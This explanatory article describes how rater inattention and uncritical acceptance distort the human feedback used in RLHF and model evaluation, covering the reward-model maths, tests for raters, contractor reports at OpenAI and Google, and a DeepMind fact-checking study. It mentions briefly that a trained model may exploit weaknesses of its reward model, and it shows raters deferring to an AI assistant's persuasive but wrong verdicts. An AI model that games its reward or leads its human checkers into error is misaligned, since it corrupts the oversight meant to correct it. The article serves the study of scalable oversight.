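# How rater inattention and uncritical acceptance distort the human feedback used to train and score language models

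## How human judgments train and score language models, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. After its first round of training, a model can continue almost any text, but it has learned only which words tend to follow which, so its continuations may be useless or harmful. Developers therefore pay or invite people to judge its answers, then train it to produce the kind of answers they preferred. Researchers call these people annotators, labellers, evaluators or raters. Similar judgments are also used to rank finished models against one another, so a rater's mistake can harm a model's training or distort the score it later receives.

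### From a judgment to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Then they show raters two or more of the model's own answers to a prompt and ask which is better, because comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would rate a new answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

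Language models are trained and scored on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater chose. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record why. The rater may have known the right name, or may simply have liked the longer, more courteous reply.

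To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B, for a prompt x, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't establish a reward above which answers are true. Similarly, Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

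Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising a loss, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer in each of n pairs and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, that pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the pair adds about 2.13, and training will push the two rewards towards the rater's verdict. The formula is the same whether or not the label is correct, so a label flip, a label that names the worse answer as the better one, pushes the rewards in the wrong direction.

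The last stage maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the language model under training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood after the first stage. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ, and τ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty the model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The penalty slows this exploitation, but it applies whether the reward is mistaken or sound.

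In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) writes that when several people judge the same answers, developers combine their verdicts, often by majority, before training the reward model. He also notes that some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, do without a separate reward model. These methods train on the same human choices, so they are affected by the same errors.

### Scores, and where people still do the rating

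Raters can compare answers or grade each one separately, for instance on a scale of 1 to 5. Lambert says the common practice is to train on comparisons. Some forms ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but the early work that used eight steps reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

Models are scored using the same kinds of human judgment as in training. Arena, a public site, shows visitors two answers and lets them vote for one or declare a tie. In other evaluations, raters judge whether each answer is right, and the model's score is the share that passed. Both kinds of score summarize people's judgments, so any errors in those judgments carry over into the scores.

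Developers no longer depend on people for every judgment. A program can compare a mathematical result with a known solution, or check a mechanical rule such as "start each sentence with the letter g". Other language models can also act as judges. Coyne describes them as much cheaper than human feedback and, in initial studies, about as good on benchmarks. Developers still use human ratings where no such check is available. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name safety training, personalization and evaluation as the areas where preference judgments are still central. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown.

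### Accuracy and groundedness

Raters who check facts may be judging either accuracy or groundedness, which are easy to confuse. An answer is accurate if what it says is true, and grounded if the source that the model was given or cites supports what it says.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a leaflet about the Eiffel Tower. A misprint in the leaflet puts the tower's completion in 1899 instead of 1889, and the leaflet omits the height. A summary that repeats the 1899 date is grounded in the leaflet but false. If the summary adds that the tower is over 300 metres tall, that claim is true, but nothing in the leaflet supports it.

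Anyone with patience can check groundedness against the leaflet, but checking accuracy takes outside knowledge or a search. A rater who finds "1899" in the leaflet and ticks "accurate" has made an error despite reading closely. For the same reason, a high groundedness score is weak evidence that a model's answers are true unless somebody has also checked that the sources are accurate.

### Inattention, uncritical acceptance and honest disagreement

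Inattention means judging without the effort the task needs, so that the label carries little information about the answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the rater on each item as either careful, choosing according to true preferences, or careless, picking either answer with equal probability. If careful raters pick the better answer in a pair 90% of the time, and raters are careless on 40% of such items, the better answer's share of the labels falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. Most labels still favor the better answer, and collecting more of them would make that preference clear.

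Inattentive raters of this kind contradict themselves when they rate the same item twice, and they agree with colleagues less than careful raters do. They also fail gold questions (test items with a known verdict, hidden among the ordinary tasks), both by rejecting good answers and by passing bad ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the model answered "Hello" with an offer of help. Another gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt; the 47 suggests that the person had not read it carefully. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", the term in survey research for replies from people who hold no opinion on the matter. They inferred this from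 the content of the exchanges, but a bored rater could give the same scores. They argue against that explanation by pointing out that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks. Whether a rater was bored or had no opinion matters less for a question of fact, because in either case the label carries no information about whether the answer is true.

Uncritical acceptance means judging an answer right because it looks right, without checking it. Raters who do this can be perfectly consistent, giving the same verdict a week later and often agreeing with each other because the same fluent writing persuaded them. The sign of the habit is that they accept many wrong answers and reject hardly any right ones. The share of wrong answers that raters judge to be right is called the false acceptance rate or, in many papers, the false positive rate. Measuring it requires a set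 of answers already known to be wrong.

If the worse answer in the earlier preference pair is false but better written, raters will choose it every time on the four items in ten that they don't check, instead of choosing at random. The true answer's share then drops to 54%. If they leave five in ten unchecked, it drops to 45%, and the majority label is wrong. Hiring more raters with the same habit would only make the wrong majority look more reliable.

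Careful raters can also disagree honestly, because the question has no single answer or because they understand it differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each can apply that reading consistently. Raters who disagree honestly therefore contradict one another more than they contradict themselves, and their disagreements should be common on matters of taste or value and rare on dates and sums. Honest disagreement is hard to separate cleanly from inconsistency, because people also make up their minds on the spot. One PRISM participant scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.

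According to Coyne, the meaning of disagreement among raters depends on what developers want from them. If raters stand in for the designers or supply evidence about a fact, disagreement suggests that someone has made a mistake. If they represent the views of a population, disagreement is part of the finding, and removing the dissenters would falsify it. Accuracy and groundedness are mostly questions of fact, so it makes sense to say that raters can miss errors when judging them.

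### Saving effort

Survey researchers have studied careless answers for decades under the name of satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1956 term for settling on the first option that is good enough. In surveys, it means giving a merely adequate answer to save effort. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling data resembles filling in a questionnaire closely enough for much of this research to carry over. Answering properly means understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment and fitting it to the options, and people skimp on each of these steps. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents leave some options unread. Respondents also tend to skip instructions, and they take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer.

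The shortcut a rater takes affects the labels they produce. Some raters choose the option in the same position every time, which is called straightlining. Others say yes whatever the question, which is called acquiescence. When "yes" means "this answer is correct", acquiescence produces the same labels as uncritical acceptance.

Treating careless ratings as coin tosses is convenient but probably understates the problem, because careless answers can lean in one direction. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish university students a questionnaire in which one item told them to mark "Neutral". The 126 students (11.33%) who didn't do so also used the scale systematically differently from the rest, in a way consistent with a tendency to agree. These were unpaid students filling in a paper form about sustainable development, so the rate need not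 hold for paid raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found a lean in data much closer to AI training, the PluriHarms dataset, in which people scored how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The design of the task can also encourage raters to accept errors. In pre-labelling, software proposes a label and the rater confirms or corrects it. Eckman and colleagues report that this saves time, but that labellers may come to trust the suggestions and leave errors uncorrected. In a conference talk, Eckman (2025) described unfinished work by Beck and colleagues on the same problem. The example on her slide is a groundedness check in which a small table of carbon emissions gives the figure 533, next to an AI's claim that the figure is 523 and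 the question "Is this correct?" Labellers under-reported errors when they trusted AI more, and also when they had to supply the right figure themselves, apparently because some avoided the extra work.

Raters can misjudge answers even when they make an effort. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons. For example, a conscientious rater who cannot check a claim about tax law may still approve it because it reads well. The paper links unreliable labels to reward models that give too much weight to length or agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness.

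Raters' effort is also hard to judge from their behaviour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow what raters read before they chose between two answers. Raters reread an answer in roughly half the trials, most often the one they ended up choosing, and rarely returned to the prompt. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between raters, while long reading times were associated with lower agreement. Hard items may well take longer and also divide people, so a slower rater is not necessarily a better one, and raters who agree can still be wrong.

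### A rater who accepts everything

According to both Coyne and *Users as Annotators* (2025), developers usually check their raters by comparing verdicts with gold labels (verdicts the developers treat as correct) or by measuring how often raters agree with one another. A small example shows what both checks can miss.

Suppose a rater accepts 100 answers without checking any of them, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The rater's verdicts match the gold labels 80% of the time, which would pass a test with a pass mark of 75%. But the rater has caught none of the 20 errors, so the false acceptance rate is 100%. If these verdicts were used to evaluate the model, it would get a perfect score.

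Now add a second rater who does the same. The two agree on every answer. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, is meant to guard against cheap agreement by subtracting what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters accept every answer, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If one of them rejects one answer out of 100, they still agree on 99, but kappa is 0.

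Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong. A rater who accepts every answer is 80% accurate but catches none of the errors. A rater who tosses a coin is only 50% accurate on average, but catches 10 of the errors while also rejecting 40 right answers. Gold labels and agreement between raters would both quickly expose the rater who guesses. Either check could miss the rater who accepts everything, because 80% accuracy looks respectable and two such raters would agree on every answer.

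The last two kinds of rater in the comparison both miss some errors. One catches only the five crudest errors and accepts everything else. The other checks every answer but makes mistakes, catching 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejecting 12 of the 80 good answers. The agreement figures are for two raters of the same kind. They assume that two raters who catch only the crudest errors catch the same five, and that two who check every answer make their mistakes independently.

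| Rater | Verdicts that match the gold label | False acceptance rate | Agreement between two such raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Catches only the five crudest errors | 85% | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| Checks, with slips | 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.18 |

The rater who checks catches the most errors but has the same accuracy as the one who accepts everything. Two raters who check also have a kappa so low that a manager might well replace them. The two who see only crude errors have the best accuracy in the table and a perfect kappa, yet they miss three quarters of the errors. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that occurs because both raters miss the same errors.

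Researchers can't detect missed errors from accuracy or agreement alone. They need gold questions that include enough wrong answers, some of them plausible, and they need to count separately how many of those answers raters accept. That count can also help them correct an evaluation score for rater error, but only if they know which answers were wrong.

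## Contract raters at OpenAI and Google

AI companies outsource much of their routine rating to other firms. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, about one such project at OpenAI. Cox (2026) found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT, then rate and criticise its replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to him that it also uses human review.

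According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor on the project first summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores them from one to seven. Much of the judgment concerns manner. OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less flattery and no claims to personal experience, such as "as a chef". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that the contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that at least one other team probably does. A contractor who followed the instructions exactly could therefore give a seven to a polite, well-organised reply with a wrong date.

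The work pays over $50 an hour, which is high for this kind of job, but one contractor called it "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Eight days after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI in their work. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One of them said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". One contractor admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

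The firms employ a second layer of contractors to review the first layer's work. Under the written rules, these reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or use AI for their own work, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would make the next case harder to detect.

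Most of these clues are in what a rater writes, so they mainly help catch people who paste a chatbot's prose into a comment box. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on that one leaves almost no evidence, so the number of dismissals probably understates how often raters copy a chatbot's verdict.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

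AI help can improve a rating, so a complete ban has a downside. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on the reward model of the same name, compared people who could use language models to check facts with people who worked alone. It reports that the assisted group did better, by 87% to 81% on one measure and 77% to 76% on another, and that the advantage was clearest on tasks with an objective answer. It also found that language models have strong biases of their own when they act as raters.

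A rater who uses a chatbot to look up a date and then decides may well produce a better label, but one who copies the chatbot's preference passes on its biases as a human judgment. If ten raters consult the same chatbot, they'll mostly agree, and the developer will count one opinion ten times and pay much more for it than if it had queried the chatbot directly.

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies. This person said they either pay "zero attention to the results" and choose at random, or deliberately pick the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That is about right for a single rater among a hundred, provided the others are careful. If the other 99 choose the better answer 90% of the time, one rater who guesses lowers the average to 89.6%, and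 one who always picks the worse answer lowers it to 89.1%.

### Google's rule against skipping

Raters can also produce bad labels by following their instructions. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on new instructions at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi whose contractors rate the answers of Google's Gemini models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both the old and new versions. Raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt" were originally told "please skip this task". They were then told "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", and were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

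According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the old rule let a contractor with no scientific background skip a specialised question about cardiology. The new rule allowed contractors to skip only prompts that were missing a large part of the information and harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping hadn't been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

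Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood. The company also pointed to its new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, which mainly tests whether answers are faithful to the supplied material rather than whether they are factually accurate.

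Google is right that a layperson can tell whether a cardiology answer is well laid out. But if one overall rating has to cover both the layout and the medicine, a fluent wrong answer will score well, and averaging more laypeople's ratings won't correct this. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, as it says, they would inflate Gemini's score but not directly harm its training.

Letting raters skip prompts outside their field can make their labels more accurate. Suppose a rater gets 90% of labels right in her own field and guesses elsewhere, with half her guesses right, and 20 of her 100 prompts fall outside her field. If she has to rate them all, she'll get about 82% right. If she can skip those 20, they go to someone else, and she gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, or 90%. The notes that Google asked for could have much the same effect if someone used them to set those ratings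 aside, but Google didn't say in its statement whether anyone would.

Skipping has drawbacks too. Raters can use it to avoid slow prompts, and they may not realise that they lack the knowledge to judge a plausible answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely let raters answer "neither is better", because that answer seems to carry no useful information about the pair. But a forced guess carries no more information, and in the dataset it cannot be distinguished from a real preference.

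### Pay, time and training

Raters often say they lack the time or training to do the job properly. In September 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results of a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 longer interviews, which it carried out with the advocacy group TechEquity. The full report, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median paid week of 29 hours. Some employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

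Short time limits make both inattention and uncritical acceptance more likely. A rater who has time to check only one of an answer's three claims has to guess about the other two or accept them because they sound right.

People who had worked on training AI made similar complaints to the Guardian. According to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, they described unclear instructions, little training, unreasonably short deadlines and medical answers they weren't qualified to assess. The SlashGear writer, who had done such work for several firms, also found the deadlines too short and never learned whose model was involved. Some of the vagueness in instructions is deliberate. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Anthropic as having largely let its raters use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful.

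Complaints about Google's contractors go back at least to Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Bloomberg's interviews, summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, describe people at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers at great speed for as little as $14 an hour. Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers later told The Christian Science Monitor that the job was disheartening, and one compared it to grading a school paper that the pupil had plagiarised from the internet. By April 2025 GlobalLogic workers were demanding better pay and job security, The Nation (2025) reported. It also quoted an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

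Many of these witnesses have a grievance, and a union that campaigns for such workers helped run the survey. Its 160 respondents may not be typical, and they include people who rate search results. Still, the accounts come from several employers over several years and mostly agree. The internal rules Cox obtained also support them, because a firm probably wouldn't train reviewers to look for AI use unless it expected some.

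This evidence doesn't show what share of labels are wrong. "Tons" of people in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 10%, and it includes only those whom reviewers caught. The 87% is the share of workers who regularly get unfamiliar tasks, and nobody counted those tasks or the mistakes workers made on them. The accounts also don't connect any bad label to a fault in a released model. That would be hard to do because developers mix ratings from many people with data from other sources.

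### Reviewing a sample

An expert can check a rater by redoing some of the work, but this takes a lot of the expert's time. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that, on three preference datasets, even an ideal statistical test needs between 100 and 500 expert-checked labels to separate careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week for every rater, and a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead.

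So many checks are necessary because the two answers in a pair are often close. Suppose careful people, including the expert, split 60 to 40 over which answer is better. A careful rater will match the expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a rater who guesses will match 50% of the time. It takes a lot of pairs to detect a difference of two points. When careful people split 90 to 10, they agree 82% of the time, so it takes far fewer pairs to detect a guesser. Checks on factual errors should be closer to the 90-to-10 case, as long as the expert knows the facts.

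A company can also show raters some pairs twice and see whether they choose the same answer. If a rater is careful on a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the paper puts the chance of a repeated choice at

$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ at zero, a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 90% of their choices. This check doesn't need an expert, but it can't detect uncritical acceptance.

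Speed is even easier to monitor. Very fast work is suspicious, but slow work isn't necessarily careful. When a company sets short time targets, it is harder to tell whether a fast rater is careless or just following instructions.

### Attention checks and gold questions

An attention check is an item that contains its own answer, such as "please select Response 2". It catches people who don't read at all. A gold question doesn't state its answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good one needs an answer that is certain and must be hard to tell from ordinary work, because otherwise raters can save their effort for the test items.

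They compared the two methods with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were test items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The test items were realistic gold questions for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction about which answer to select.

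Raters who passed the realistic gold questions got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gold questions therefore separated good raters from bad ones more clearly, but the difference was about three quarters of an answer out of seven per person, compared with half an answer for attention checks. Two questions are also too few to exclude guessers, who would get both right a quarter of the time. The researchers recommend using a few tens to a hundred.

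The number of questions matters less than what is in them. Take a test of ten gold questions, each showing an answer and asking whether it is correct, with a pass mark of nine. A rater who tosses a coin passes with probability

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%$$

because ten of the 1,024 equally likely sequences have nine right verdicts and one has ten. A rater who accepts everything gets full marks if all ten answers are correct. If two of them contain errors, this rater still scores eight, which is below this pass mark but would be enough on a test with a pass mark of eight.

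The table gives the chance of passing for four kinds of rater. The rater who checks catches every crude error and 60% of the plausible ones, but rejects 15% of correct answers. The first three tests have a pass mark of nine. In the last test, five answers are correct and five contain plausible errors. To pass it, raters must catch at least two of the errors and accept at least four of the correct answers.

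| Rater | No errors | Two crude errors | Two plausible errors | Five plausible errors, scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Catches only crude errors | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Checks, with slips | 54% | 66% | 37% | 76% |

A test with no errors in it favours raters who never check over those who do. Adding two crude errors screens out raters who accept everything, but not those who notice only crude errors. Plausible errors screen out both groups, but if there are only two, most raters who check also fail. Lowering the pass mark to eight would make the test worse, because raters who accept everything would always pass, while those who check would pass only 68% of the time.

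Scoring the errors separately ranks raters in the right order, but 15% of those who guess still pass. If the test is doubled to ten errors and ten correct answers, and both requirements are doubled too, about 5% of guessers pass, along with 78% of raters who check.

Gold questions that contain plausible errors are hard to make. Liu, Cai and colleagues select candidate gold questions automatically, by taking the pairs on which a reward model's confidence is highest, and suggest that experts then filter them. This yields questions with clear answers, but it probably favours easy pairs. A reward model trained on the judgements of raters who missed subtle errors may also have high confidence in the wrong answer. To test for uncritical acceptance, someone has to find or write convincing wrong answers and verify that they are wrong. In preference pairs, the wrong answer should sometimes be the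 better written one.

### Paying for care

Companies can attach a bonus to the test, so that care earns more money. A rater who knows this may still work only as hard as the test requires. As Liu, Cai and colleagues explain, luck plays a smaller part in a longer test, so a rater can ease off until they are just above the pass mark and still expect the bonus. The company has to adjust the pass mark and the payment to get the effort it wants. Even then, in their model, the chance that a rater who makes the intended effort misses the bonus shrinks only in proportion to

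$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts that chance by a factor of about 2.4. If the rater's effort were fixed in advance, it would fall exponentially.

*How Humans Help LLMs* also considers pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of the work. The company's loss from not seeing effort directly then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, a pass mark still has the advantage of giving the company firmer control over how much effort a rater makes.

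In both analyses, raters who put in more effort produce more reliable labels and do better on the test. This depends on the test containing errors that careful checking would reveal. If a company paid its bonus on the ten questions without errors, a rater who accepts everything would always earn it, while a rater who checks would miss it almost half the time.

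## Fact-checking Gemini's sentences with and without AI help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often raters misjudge whether a single AI-written sentence is accurate. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025, since revised), they took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

Each sentence's gold label, "accurate" or "inaccurate", was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking. The raters under test were 475 people from Prolific, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at this task. They worked through a tutorial, had to pass a short quiz, and could search the web. Their instructions were to put quality before quantity.

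Raters chose among five verdicts: accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, or not in need of checking. The researchers counted every verdict except "accurate" as "inaccurate". They also counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, whatever the gold label. A rater who chose that option therefore scored worse than one who guessed correctly, and some of the errors in the results are abstentions.

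### One verdict in four was wrong

Individual raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, raised agreement to 80.6%, though an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%.

Voting should have helped more than it did. If five raters each have a 75% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the mistakes clustered on the same sentences. Some of those sentences may be hard to research, and others may contain falsehoods that sound right to most people. Jain and colleagues don't report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected sentences separately, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

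Crowds have done well at a related task. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested laypeople on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Nieman Lab (2020), covering an early version of the work, reported that the average rating of ten laypeople tracked the professionals' average about as closely as the professionals tracked one another. The laypeople had seen only headlines and opening sentences. The result also depends on how much the professionals disagreed among themselves.

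### Sending the AI's doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed. The rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects exact quotes, reasons from them and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 usable runs came out as "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

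The AI rater matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, well above both the individual raters and their majority vote. As its confidence fell, however, its accuracy dropped faster than people's did. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest, which the paper calls hybridization, gains

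$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

and brings accuracy to 89.3%. When the researchers later collected fresh ratings from people who could see the AI's search results and selected quotes, the human majority got 84.5% of the 280 right, and combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the gain, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. A range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain is less likely to be pure chance, but the method still needs to be tested on new sentences.

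A larger limit is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. On the 1,638 sentences above the cut-off, the AI's accuracy works out at about 92%, which leaves about 125 errors, roughly three quarters of those remaining in the best combined result. Routing by confidence also depends on the AI being less consistent when it is wrong. If the AI reached the same wrong verdict on a sentence in all 50 runs, no person would check that sentence.

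### Which kinds of help misled raters

To find out which parts of the AI's work raters should see, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at the same time, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. Of the other nine, one saw only search results, one saw search results with selected quotes, six saw different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence, and one saw a "debate" between two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. No group was given an AI critic that only points out flaws.

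The researchers measured over-reliance by checking whether raters with AI help did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from unaided raters was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
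|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
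| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict did best of all when the AI was right. Their accuracy when it was wrong, w, follows approximately from the other figures, since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences:

$$0.605 \times 86\% + 0.395 \times w = 69.8\%, \qquad w \approx 45\%$$

Unaided raters got 61.5% of those sentences right. The full explanation therefore raised accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed.

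That average does not show a change in the kind of error. If five raters vote and each has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 41% of the time. If each has a 64% chance, the figure for raters who saw search results and quotes, the majority is right about 75% of the time. These calculations assume that raters are independent and sentences are equally hard, but voting would generally still lower accuracy in the first case and raise it in the second.

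Raters followed the assistant's wrong verdicts even though its box was labelled "experimental" and the tutorial warned them that it could make mistakes. Every form of help increased the average time they spent on a sentence, so uncritical acceptance seems a better explanation than haste. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

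The verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, but adding either a confidence score or the quotes and reasoning did, perhaps because each gives the rater a reason to stop looking. Search results and quotes leave the conclusion to the rater. They can also be sound when the AI's verdict is wrong, since the AI may find the right page and misread it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate these cases from ones where the evidence is misleading too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how raters would handle misleading quotes.

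The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The two fullest explanations produced over-reliance (p < .001 for both). Search results and quotes produced the only clear overall gain among nine forms of help (p = .023). If the nine comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one difference that strong roughly one time in five.

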